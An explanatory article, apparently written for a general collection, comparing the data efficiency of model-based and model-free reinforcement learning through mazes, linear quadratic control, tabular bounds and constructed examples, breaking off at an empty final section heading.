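# Data Efficiency of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning, and Why the Model-Based Advantage Can Vanish

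## The two approaches and how their data efficiency is compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to play board games and video games and to control robots. Training usually takes a lot of experience. A standard test on Atari video games allows 200 million frames per game, which is more than five weeks of nonstop play for a person. In a video game, gathering this experience takes only computing time, but on a physical robot every action takes real time and wears the machine. This is why data efficiency matters. Data efficiency (also called sample efficiency) is how well an agent performs for a given number of environment steps, where a step is one action in the real environment or in the benchmark that stands in for it.

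Model-free methods learn behaviour from real transitions alone. Model-based methods also learn to predict how the environment responds to actions, and use these predictions to help the agent learn or choose actions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) repeats the common expectation that model-based methods need less real experience. They often do, but in many careful comparisons the advantage shrinks or disappears because of how each kind of method learns and how researchers count real experience.

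### Learning values: a small maze

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses a classic example, a grid of six rows and nine columns with a wall that has a single opening. The state is the agent's cell, the actions are the four moves, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (here 0.95) once for every step of delay.

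Value functions predict that return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Under the best policy, the move into the goal has a Q value of 1, and the first move of a ten-step shortest route has a Q value of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. An agent that knew all these Q values would only have to pick the action with the highest one in each cell.

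Q-learning estimates them from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the step size, 0.1 in the maze. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), contains an estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. This lets the agent learn before an episode ends but makes learning slow when rewards are rare. All entries start at zero, so nothing changes until the agent reaches the goal by chance, which takes several hundred steps of random walking. That first success changes only one entry, from 0 to 0.1. The next time the agent steps into the cell beside the goal, the entry for that step rises from 0 to 0.0095, and value continues to spread back towards the start in this way, one move at a time.

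### Learning the policy directly

Policy gradient methods skip the table of values as a guide to action and adjust the policy itself. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, the usual estimate of the direction of improvement is

g = average of [ ∇θ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

The first factor is the change in θ that makes the action more likely. The second, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. Actions that turn out better than average become more likely, and those that turn out worse become less likely.

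The average has to be taken over actions that the current policy chooses, which is why these methods need so much data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, now the common example of the family. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, makes several passes of updates over that batch, discards it and collects a new one. After the first update, the data comes from a slightly outdated policy. To limit this mismatch, PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the version with this band averaged 0.82. Without any such restraint, the average was −0.39, worse than random.

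PPO is an on-policy method, which means it learns about the policy that collected the data. Off-policy methods learn about one policy from data that another produced. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the agent did next, so old transitions are as valid for training as new ones.

That lets the agent learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that it samples repeatedly. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, an agent that combines a replay buffer with a neural network that estimates Q. Replay requires off-policy learning, which motivated the choice of Q-learning. DQN revisited each transition eight times on average, according to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015). Replay can also help methods that learn a policy. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016)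 reported that it significantly improved data efficiency on Atari for ACER, an agent that trains a policy alongside a critic, a learned function that estimates future reward.

An agent's replay ratio is the number of learning updates it makes per environment step. Raising this ratio does not always help. *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments* (Aitchison, 2019) tested several DQN updates per step in the shooting game VizDoom and found no improvement, even with an adjusted learning rate. One update every four steps was enough. Later methods use much higher ratios, but they needed other changes to do so.

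"Model-free" therefore covers both agents that use a transition a few times and agents that use it for the rest of training. A model-based method can look very efficient beside the first kind and ordinary beside the second, so the result of many comparisons depends on the choice of baseline. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) argued that existing model-free techniques could be far more data-efficient than people assumed. The choice of baseline also matters when comparing model-free agents with each other. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) re-examined DrQ, an agent that trains on randomly altered copies of its images. DrQ's published gain over one popular baseline was 82%, but Korkmaz found a gain of 11% over the plain 2016 agent that DrQ builds on, which the original comparison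 left out.

### What a world model adds

A world model, in the narrow sense used here, is a learned predictor of the next state and reward given the current state and action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over those outcomes, which allows for randomness in the environment. If one observation does not reveal the whole state, the model must also infer the hidden part from the history.

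The oldest way to use one is the Dyna architecture, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. In the maze it works like this:

1. The agent takes a real action and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It applies the Q-learning update to that real transition.
3. It updates the model. Here the model is a table, and the agent writes down the outcome it has just seen for that state and action.
4. It picks a state and action from its past, looks up the predicted outcome, and applies the same Q-learning update to this simulated transition. It does so K times, then returns to step 1.

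Modern Dyna-style methods use the same loop, except that they replace the table with a neural network and often generate simulated rollouts. A simulated rollout is a sequence of predicted transitions in which each transition starts from the state where the previous one ended.

Rawat ran several agents in the maze for 3,000 steps each, with 30 repetitions. After 1,000 steps, the opening in the wall moved to the other side without any signal to the agents. The counts are the average number of goals reached.

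| Agent | First 1,000 steps | Next 2,000 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, K = 50 | 42.2 | 9.8 | 52.0 |
| Dyna, K = 5 | 34.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Policy gradient inside a neural-network model | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Q-learning (K = 0) | 2.9 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Before the wall changes, simulated practice gives Dyna a very large advantage. Afterwards Dyna still leads, but its success rate falls by almost 90%, because its tabular model and the values learned from it both point to an opening that no longer exists. The agent in the third row also has a model, but it does hardly better than Q-learning. Rawat attributes this to its neural network, which starts from random weights and needs many real transitions before its predictions are useful.

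The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. Plain Q-learning uses each transition once and then discards it. Rawat did not include a Q-learner with a replay buffer, which in a deterministic maze would train on much the same transitions as Dyna.

Creating training data is only one use of a model. A second is to improve value targets. Instead of bootstrapping after one real step, the agent can roll the model forward for H steps, add up the predicted rewards, and ask the critic only about what lies beyond:

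G = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ rᴴ₋₁ + γᴴ Q(s_H, a_H)

Here the model predicts the rewards r and the final state s_H. A longer rollout relies more on the model and less on the critic, which helps when the model is more accurate than the critic.

The third use is choosing actions. Before each real move, the agent tries candidate actions in the model and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) added this lookahead to two existing model-free agents on simulated robot manipulation. Both learned faster, most clearly on harder tasks such as hanging up a tool. Many systems combine these uses, and some, including Song and colleagues' system, also use the model to calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted return.

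Model-based methods are usually said to be more data-efficient for two reasons. First, a model can learn from every transition. During the first several hundred steps in the maze, Q-learning receives only zero rewards and learns nothing, while the model learns where each move leads. The difference is larger with images, since a 64-by-64 colour picture gives the model 12,288 numbers to predict and the reward is a single number, although those 12,288 may not all be relevant to the reward. Second, simulated practice requires no environment steps. An agent can rehearse fifty times between two real actions using only extra computation.

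### How prediction errors grow

Rehearsal is only as good as the model, and small errors can grow quickly over a rollout. Let e(k) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after k steps. The next prediction goes wrong for two reasons. It starts from a state that is already off by e(k), and the model would make some fresh error, at most ε, even from the right state. If the model maps two nearby states to predictions at most L times as far apart, the worst case is

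e(k+1) = L e(k) + ε

Starting from e(0) = 0, this adds up to e(k) = ε (Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1), or simply kε when L = 1. Everything hangs on L. With a one-step error of ε = 0.01:

| | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| L = 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| L = 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink at every step and the total never exceeds ε / (1 − L), which is 0.05 for L = 0.8. When L is 1.2, as it might be for a robot that is losing its balance, the same model's error after 20 steps is 187 times its one-step error. Discounting with γ = 0.95 does not keep this error from increasingly affecting the value estimate, because each further step multiplies the error's weight by 0.95 but its size by roughly 1.2.

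In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved the bound for stochastic environments and showed that L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, but in other cases the error in real rollouts may be well below it. The obvious remedy is to keep rollouts short. Song and colleagues instead predict a block of future states at once, so that no prediction is the input to the next.

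### Two ways of measuring efficiency

Researchers compare data efficiency either by the score after a fixed number of steps or by the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score. The two measures can rank methods differently when learning curves cross. Suppose method A passes a score of 50 after 40,000 steps and then levels off at 60, while method B passes 50 only after 70,000 steps but reaches 80 by 100,000. After 100,000 steps, B scores 20 points higher. If the target is a score of 50, A needs little more than half as much data as B, but if the target is 70, A never reaches it. The choice of measure also affects how large an advantage looks, because once curves flatten, a two-point gap in score may correspond to a doubling of the data.

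The most widely used fixed budget is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. The ranking there says little about other budgets. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) found that its agent, SimPLe, led PPO at 100,000 steps and had lost that lead by 500,000. Even within one set of training runs the measure can change the winner. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER on 49 Atari games. By average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games and ACER 18. By reward over the last 100 episodes ACER won 28 and PPO 19. (ACER has the replay buffer, so a buffer does not guarantee the faster start.)

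There is a theoretical reason to expect such crossings. Korkmaz starts from a known result on value functions that are linear in d features. Leaving aside constants, logarithmic factors and the length of an episode, the average shortfall per episode after N episodes is d/√N + √d·I, where I measures how badly the features fit the problem. The first term comes from having to learn many parameters and shrinks with more data, while the second comes from the poor fit and remains. A small, crude representation can therefore perform better than a larger, more accurate one early in training and worse later. The proof covers only the linear case, but the same tradeoff exists wherever one method has more to learn than another.

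Finally, scores and their averages vary a great deal from run to run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) estimated that measuring a median score on Atari 100k reliably would take about 50 to 100 runs, which is too many for most research projects. An agent's ranking can also depend on whether the median or the mean is used. In Korkmaz's own results at 100,000 steps, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the 2016 agent that underlies DrQ has the best median of seven model-free agents, 0.23 against 0.09 for the runner-up, but only the third-best mean.

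## Linear control: a gap that can be proved

The maze comparison was a single experiment, but for a few simple classes of problem, researchers can prove how much data each kind of method needs. The main example with continuous states and actions is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering.

The state x is a list of n numbers, such as the positions and speeds of a machine's parts, and the action u is a list of d numbers, such as motor forces. The next state is

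x′ = A x + B u + w

where A and B are fixed matrices and w is fresh random noise at every step. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises both distance from zero and large actions, and the aim is to keep the total cost low. An engineer who knows A and B can compute the best policy exactly. It is linear, u = Kx, and the matrix K comes from a formula called the Riccati equation. The value function of any stable linear policy is quadratic, xᵀPx plus a constant. A learner therefore has to estimate either A and B, which hold n² + nd numbers, or P, which holds about n²/2.

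### One state variable and 1,000 steps

In a simple example, a single state variable follows x′ = ax + w under a fixed policy, where a = 0.9 and w is noise. The cost is x² and the discount factor is 0.95. The value function is px² plus a constant. The expected value of x′² is a²x² plus a noise term that affects only the constant, so p = 1 + 0.95a²p. This gives p = 1/(1 − 0.95 · 0.81), or about 4.34.

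The model-based plug-in method estimates a by least squares, choosing the value that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors along the trajectory, and then puts the estimate into the formula for p. Mann and Wald showed in 1943 that the standard error of the estimate after T steps is about √((1 − a²)/T). For T = 1,000 this is 0.0138, or 1.5% of a. Near a = 0.9, p changes about 32 times as fast as a, so the error in p is about 0.44, or 10%. The error grows because the value adds up many future steps, and a slightly wrong rate of decay affects all of them.

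Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) is a model-free alternative that never estimates a. It finds the p and the constant that make the value of x agree, on average over the trajectory, with the cost plus the discounted value of x′. A similar large-sample calculation gives an error of about 16% after 1,000 steps, so LSTD needs roughly 2.6 times as much data as the plug-in method. The difference comes from the noise. The model predicts x′ with an error of w, whatever the state. LSTD uses x′², which differs from its mean by 2axw plus a term in w². That error is largest when x is large, and LSTD gives those states the most weight.

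### Tu and Recht's separation

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) extended this comparison to n dimensions. The learner estimates P from one long trajectory under a fixed stable policy, and its error is the expected squared error summed over P's entries. In the limit of large T, with undiscounted average cost, LSTD has the larger error for every stable policy.

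To find out how much larger, they studied a family of simple systems in which A + BK is a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of a projection. For these systems, the plug-in error is at most of order n²/T, while the LSTD error is at least of order n³/T. They also proved that no method can do better than order n²/T across this family. LSTD therefore needs on the order of n times as much data as the plug-in method to reach the same error.

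This gap does not come from throwing away old data, since LSTD uses the whole trajectory at once. Both methods have on the order of n² unknowns, but they get different amounts of information from a transition. The model has n separate equations to fit, one for each coordinate of x′, and each contains the noise of only one coordinate. LSTD has one equation, about the total value, and the noise from all n coordinates adds up in it. (LSTD is equivalent to fitting a linear model too, but a model of the squares and products of the state variables.)

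Tu and Recht needed stronger assumptions for the problem of finding a good policy. The cost is the squared length of x, with no penalty on actions, and the controller can cancel Ax completely, so under the best policy the next state is only new noise. The learner gets N trajectories of T steps each. The model-based method takes random actions, fits A and B by least squares, and solves the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact, which is called certainty-equivalent control. The model-free method is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which randomly perturbs each action and then adjusts K according to the cost that followed.

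REINFORCE usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected cost, to reduce the variance of its updates. The table gives the excess cost over the best policy, omitting constants, for another simple family of systems. The entry for the fitted model is an upper bound, and the others are lower bounds. The last column gives each bound divided by nd/N for n = 10, d = 5 and T = 20.

| Method | Excess cost | Ratio | Example |
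|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 | 1 |
| REINFORCE, effectively no baseline | T²dn³/N | T²n² | 40,000 |
| REINFORCE, exact value function | Tdn²/N | Tn | 200 |
| REINFORCE, exact advantage | d²n/N | d | 5 |

The first REINFORCE row is so high because the method multiplies each perturbation by the sum of all later costs. That sum grows with T and n, although the perturbation has little effect on most of it. Subtracting the value function removes the predictable part of the sum but leaves the noise from later steps. Replacing the sum with the exact advantage also removes that noise, leaving only the randomness of the perturbation.

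Tu and Recht gave REINFORCE the exact value function and advantage, which an agent would have to estimate in practice, so in this respect the comparison favours the model-free side. However, the proof covers only one schedule of step sizes, and REINFORCE uses each trajectory for a single update. No algorithm can improve on the order nd/N here if d is at most n/2.

### Why a rough model can be good enough for control

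A 10% error in a value estimate can have a much smaller effect on control performance. Suppose a controller tries to cancel the state of the scalar system x′ = 0.9x + u + w, but its estimate of the coefficient 0.9 is off by 0.0138. Apart from the noise w, each step then shrinks the state to 1.4% of its size instead of to zero, which raises the long-run cost by 0.02%.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that this holds for the LQR in general. If the errors in A and B are at most ε, the excess cost of certainty-equivalent control is at most a constant times ε², because small changes to the best policy barely affect its cost. Model error typically falls as 1/√N with N samples, so the excess cost falls as 1/N.

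The guarantee applies only when the model error is small enough. With a larger error, the controller may fail to keep the system stable. An earlier method by Dean and colleagues designs the controller to tolerate model errors. Its bound on the excess cost is proportional to ε instead of ε², but the bound holds for larger errors. With very little data, treating the model as exact can therefore be the worse choice.

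### Better model-free methods for the same problem

LSTD and REINFORCE are old algorithms, and later ones have stronger guarantees. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li and Xie, 2026) lists the progress for policy gradient methods. Early proofs guaranteed an excess cost below ε after on the order of 1/ε⁵ steps. Later ones lowered this to 1/ε², 1/ε^1.5 and finally 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the excess cost tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps at the first rate, but only ten times as many at the last.

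The main problem that Li and Xie study has no noise after the random starting state. This favours the model-based method, because n + d sufficiently varied transitions determine A and B exactly. The method therefore needs the same number of steps for any accuracy ε, while the guarantee for policy gradient requires more steps as ε shrinks. They argue for the model-free method because it can improve the policy after only a few steps and with little computation.

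*Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (Song, Gros and Iannelli, 2025) also reached 1/ε for systems with noise. Its method estimates the matrices for the policy update without estimating A and B separately. It reuses one dataset for every update, while the earlier methods it compares against collect new data each time. The proof assumes that the learner can sample states at random instead of following a trajectory, and the method uses the covariance of the noise.

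The 1/ε rate matches that of certainty-equivalent control, so the data requirement of model-free methods need not grow faster as the accuracy target gets stricter. This does not close Tu and Recht's gap, however. In their results, the error of both methods already shrinks as 1/N, and the difference is in how the error depends on n, d and T. In the newer rates, that dependence is part of the constants, so they do not show that model-free methods need as little data as model-based ones in high dimensions.

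### Small problems with a table for every state

The comparison is more complete for tabular problems, which have a finite number of states and actions and a separate entry for each. Theorists often assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request, which leaves out the problem of exploration. Let M be the number of state-action pairs, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest acceptable error. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed in the worst case is:

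| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| Model-based planning | M / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Plain Q-learning | M / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | M / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Lower limit for any method | M / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |

Model-based planning here means counting how often each next state occurs and then computing the best policy for those frequencies. It can work even when the data is too sparse to estimate the model accurately. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.95, the model has a billion transition probabilities, but the formula gives only 200 million samples for an error of 2, a tenth of the largest possible return. This is possible because planning uses the probabilities only to average the value of the next state, and many of the individual errors cancel in that average.

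Plain Q-learning needs more samples by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this factor comes from the algorithm and not from loose analysis in earlier proofs. It constructs a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs that many samples, and attributes the loss to overestimation. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Q-learning uses this maximum in its targets, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states.

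With only one action, Q-learning has no maximum to take and becomes ordinary temporal difference learning, which evaluates a fixed policy. Li, Cai and colleagues found that it then reaches the lower limit, so the model has no advantage in the worst-case rate. In the LQR, even policy evaluation shows a gap. One difference between the two settings is that a tabular model has far more entries than the value function, while in the LQR the model and value function are similar in size.

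A change to Q-learning removes the gap for control as well. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (Wainwright, 2019) presents an algorithm that keeps a reference copy of the Q table and uses a large batch of samples to estimate accurately what one update would do to it. For each later sample, the algorithm calculates the target from both the current table and the reference, then adds the difference to the accurate estimate. Both calculations use the same random next state, so most of the noise cancels when the tables are similar. The algorithm stores no transition probabilities. *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) reaches the same worst-case limit with another model-free algorithm.

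The guarantees still differ when data is scarce. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that model-based planning is optimal from about M/(1 − γ) samples, where M is the number of state-action pairs. For γ = 0.95, that is 20 samples per pair. The guarantee for variance-reduced Q-learning starts at about M/(1 − γ)³ samples, or 8,000 per pair. Nobody had shown that model-free methods must fail below this point, so the difference may come from the proofs rather than the algorithms.

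### When the model class is wrong

In all these results, the learner can represent the true dynamics. A table can hold any transition probabilities, and LQR dynamics are linear by definition. If the model class excludes the true dynamics, some error remains however much data the learner collects. In the scalar example, if the closest allowed value of a is 0.88, the plug-in estimate of p settles at 3.78 instead of 4.34, an error of 13%.

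A wrong model can still be useful early on. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies a controller that assumes A and B are a weighted combination of k known matrices, which might come from data on similar systems. The controller only has to learn the k weights, but no combination fits the true system exactly. The paper measures regret, the extra cost compared with using the best controller from the start.

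For an unknown system with no such assumption, the best possible regret grows as √(d²nT). The restricted controller's regret grows as √(kdT), plus a term proportional to T that depends on how badly the matrices fit. With n = 9, d = 2 and k = 2, and leaving aside constants and logarithms, the regret is 6√T for the unrestricted controller and 2√T plus the misfit term for the restricted one. If the misfit adds 0.01 to the regret per step, the restricted controller has lower regret only for the first 160,000 steps.

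Some model-free methods share this problem. If the dynamics are not linear, the value function is generally not quadratic, so LSTD with quadratic features converges to a wrong estimate of it. REINFORCE avoids the problem because it measures costs on the real system. Its updates point in the right direction on average whatever the dynamics are, although it still cannot do better than the best linear policy.

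## Simple rules and complicated values: when a model generalises better

A replay buffer already does much of what people expect from a world model, and its transitions contain no prediction errors. A world model can improve on this only by predicting transitions the agent has not experienced. But a value network also generalises to new states, so it is not obvious why learning a model first should help.

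Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question. They point out two cases in which a model has no advantage over replay. A tabular model predicts nothing about transitions it has not recorded. And if the model and the value function are linear in the same features, evaluating a policy through the model gives exactly the same result as evaluating it from the data. (Linear control escapes the second case because its dynamics are linear and its value function is quadratic.)

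### Ten switches

Suppose an environment has ten switches and ten actions, each of which flips one switch. The agent earns a reward when all ten are on. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a table of Q values has 10,240 entries.

A learner that knows that no switch affects another has much less to learn. It can try each action twice, once with only the odd-numbered switches on and once with only the even-numbered ones on. These 20 transitions show what every action does to every switch in both positions, which is enough to determine the outcome of all 10,240. Researchers call such dynamics factored, meaning that each variable's next value depends only on the action and a few of the current variables.

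The same 20 transitions are useless for Q-learning, however often the agent replays them, because none of them brings a reward. But an agent with the model and the reward rule can work out a route to the reward from any combination.

A value network could still do well here, because the best value depends only on how many switches are off. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a version without this simple pattern, in which each action flips two switches and the reward comes when all are off. The dynamics are hardly more complicated, but flipping two switches never changes whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only from an even number. The value is therefore zero when an odd number are on and positive when an even number are on. Changing any one switch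 changes whether the value is zero, so knowing nine of the ten does not help predict whether it is.

Zhu and colleagues proved that logic circuits of a fixed depth can compute these dynamics with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the number of switches, but need exponentially many gates to compute the optimal value function. This gap depends on the fixed depth, because a deeper circuit can go through the switches one at a time and track whether the count so far is odd or even, using only a few gates per switch.

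### Why fitting a model first can rule out more

Young and colleagues compare two idealised learners with the same data and the same prior knowledge, namely the reward function and a class of possible dynamics. Each possible set of dynamics has one optimal Q function. The model-based learner discards all dynamics that disagree with the data and keeps the Q functions of the rest. The model-free learner keeps every Q function from the class that satisfies the Bellman equation on each observed transition:

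Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

This is close to running Q-learning on a fixed replay buffer until it converges. According to the theorem, the model-based learner never keeps more Q functions than the model-free learner, and sometimes keeps fewer.

If some dynamics fit the data, their optimal Q function satisfies the Bellman equation on every transition they produce, including the observed ones. The model-free learner therefore keeps every Q function that the model-based learner keeps.

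Young and colleagues use an example with two switches and a countdown from 2 to 0. The agent can flip the first switch, flip the second or do nothing, and it earns a reward of 1 if both switches are on when the countdown reaches 0. The model-based and model-free learners are both given the fact that neither switch affects the other. The data consists of six transitions in which the countdown goes from 2 to 1, covering each of the three actions once with both switches off and once with both on.

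1. The six transitions show what every action does to each switch in either position. Only one set of dynamics fits, so the model-based learner is left with the correct Q function. With both switches off and two moves left, for instance, flipping the first is worth 1, because the agent can flip the second on the next move.
2. Now take a wrong Q function that is 1 in the rewarded state and 0 everywhere else. All six transitions have zero reward and lead to states where this function is 0. The Bellman equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0, so the function passes.
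3. Prior knowledge does not exclude the wrong function either. It would be correct if both switches went off after every move, and the class includes those dynamics.

The advantage disappears with a tabular class. Any Q function that passes the Bellman check is optimal for some table of transitions. It stays optimal when the entries for observed transitions are replaced with what actually happened, so the model-based learner cannot rule it out either. Entries cannot be replaced separately like this when the switches are independent, because changing what an action does to a switch in one combination changes it in every combination.

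The proof requires deterministic dynamics and a model class that contains the true dynamics. It doesn't establish how a particular value network performs on a particular problem. If the network started with the right values, for example, learning a model could only make performance worse.

### Tests with neural networks

Young and colleagues first tested the idea in a nine-cell maze with a fixed goal and movable walls. The training data contained every transition for layouts with one wall, but only some transitions for a few layouts with two. All three agents used DQN. One trained on the data itself, and the others on simulated rollouts of one or ten steps that started from states in the data. In the table, an agent succeeds if, in most of its 30 runs, it learned the best action in every cell of the two-wall layouts.

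| Data from two-wall layouts | No model | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Path to the goal only | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Farthest cell only | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows the difference most clearly. In one cell of the new layout, moving right is correct, but in every one-wall layout moving up is better. The data for the new layout contains only the move to the right, so the agent without a model wrongly carries over the preference for moving up. The model has learned that walls block movement, and it correctly predicts the results of the missing moves. It used an ordinary network with no built-in assumption that cells behave alike.

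The main experiments let the agents collect their own data in three environments:

- ProcMaze generates a new maze for every episode.
- ButtonGrid has several buttons on a five-by-five grid. Stepping on a button turns it on or off, and the reward comes when all are on.
- PanFlute has n pipes of different lengths. Each action sends a pulse up one pipe, and the reward comes when pulses reach the ends of all pipes at once. This requires n actions in exactly the right order, which random play achieves with probability 1/nⁿ. For nine pipes, that is one in 387 million.

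The baseline was DQN with a replay buffer. The model-based agents replaced each batch of 320 real transitions with 32 simulated rollouts of ten steps. Every agent made a million updates, over either 100,000 or a million environment steps. Young and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the amount of exploration separately for each agent.

In the larger mazes and with more buttons, the agent with a simple model clearly outperformed replay after a million steps, and its lead was larger after 100,000. A more flexible model, which first compresses each observation into a set of categories, also outperformed replay after a million steps but did much worse after 100,000. The benefit of a model therefore disappears if learning the model takes too much data.

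In PanFlute, agents did better with some learned models than with a perfect one. The true reward is zero unless all pulses arrive together, but the learned models predicted a partial reward when most of them did, which gave the agent a direction to improve in. To test this explanation, Young and colleagues stopped training the model at different points and trained new agents inside each version. Agents learned fastest with a model that had trained for an intermediate time. Part of the advantage in PanFlute therefore came from helpful errors, which would be harmful in other tasks.

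The environments were also chosen to suit models. In all three, the agent occasionally jumped to a rewarding state at random, so the model could learn about the reward before the agent could reach it unaided. Removing these jumps generally hurt the model-based agent, and in PanFlute, replay then performed better after a million steps. In OpenGrid, an empty grid where each position is a separate input that shares no features with the others, the simple model fell further behind replay as the grid grew. The model could only memorise transitions there, and the replay buffer already stored those exactly.

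### An exponential gap

Sun, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) that the gap in data efficiency between model-based and model-free methods can grow exponentially with episode length. Their example works like a combination lock. The agent makes a series of binary choices, and the state records them. At the end, every wrong choice in the record turns into a 2. The reward is 1 if there are no 2s and 0 otherwise.

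An agent that looks at the final state can work out the combination from a single failed attempt by reversing the choices marked with a 2, while an agent that sees only values learns only that the attempt was worth 0. With 20 choices, trying the 1,048,576 combinations one by one takes about 524,000 episodes on average.

The result depends on Sun and colleagues' strict definition of "model-free", under which an algorithm can access information about a state only through the values or actions its candidate functions assign to it. All failed final states have the value 0 under every candidate, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. Adding candidates for other reward functions, such as one that gives a reward of 1 unless the third choice is marked with a 2, lets the algorithm identify the state and removes the gap. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*,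 Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) note that the definition does not fit large neural networks well, and that the failure depends on sparse rewards.

Sun and colleagues' model-based algorithm works for factored problems in general, but it must be given in advance which variables influence which. It also has no obvious efficient implementation, so its guarantee covers how much data it needs but not how much computation.

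### When the value function is too complicated for the network

In the lock, the difficulty is getting information about the values. Dong and colleagues built a problem in which a network of reasonable size cannot even represent good values. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Action 0 doubles the state and drops the whole-number part. Action 1 does the same and adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ). For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces.

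In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. With H = 4, the state 0.10110 becomes 0.0110 under action 0 and 0.0111 under action 1. The reward is the first digit, minus a small penalty for action 1. Placing 1s that will reach the front later increases future reward, so the best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. That digit changes 2ᴴ⁺¹ − 1 times as the state goes from 0 to 1. The optimal value function is a fractal, and for γ = 0.95, where H is 20, the optimal policy has about 2.1 million pieces.

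Dong and colleagues proved that the number of pieces a piecewise linear policy needs to earn at least 92% of the best return grows exponentially with H. They also generated 1,000 simple random dynamics with a horizon of ten steps, and 8.6% of these had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the random dynamics to fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

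On one of these problems, DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. Two Dyna-style methods, SLBO and MBPO, also failed. They used a model to train networks that still had to represent the complicated policy or values. Looking three steps ahead in a learned model before each action came close to the best return, because each step of lookahead can double the number of pieces in the policy. The way an agent uses a model can therefore matter as much as having one.

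It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Dong and colleagues tested several simulated robot tasks, including a humanoid and a hand that turns a cube, and found that a large enough network could represent a Q function that matched the best known performance on every task. Lookahead sped up learning on these tasks but did not improve the final result. Zhu and colleagues found that networks approximated the dynamics and rewards of simulated robots more accurately than the optimal Q function. This supports the idea that values are often harder to learn, although small errors in the dynamics can still grow over a rollout.

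### When the value is simpler than the dynamics

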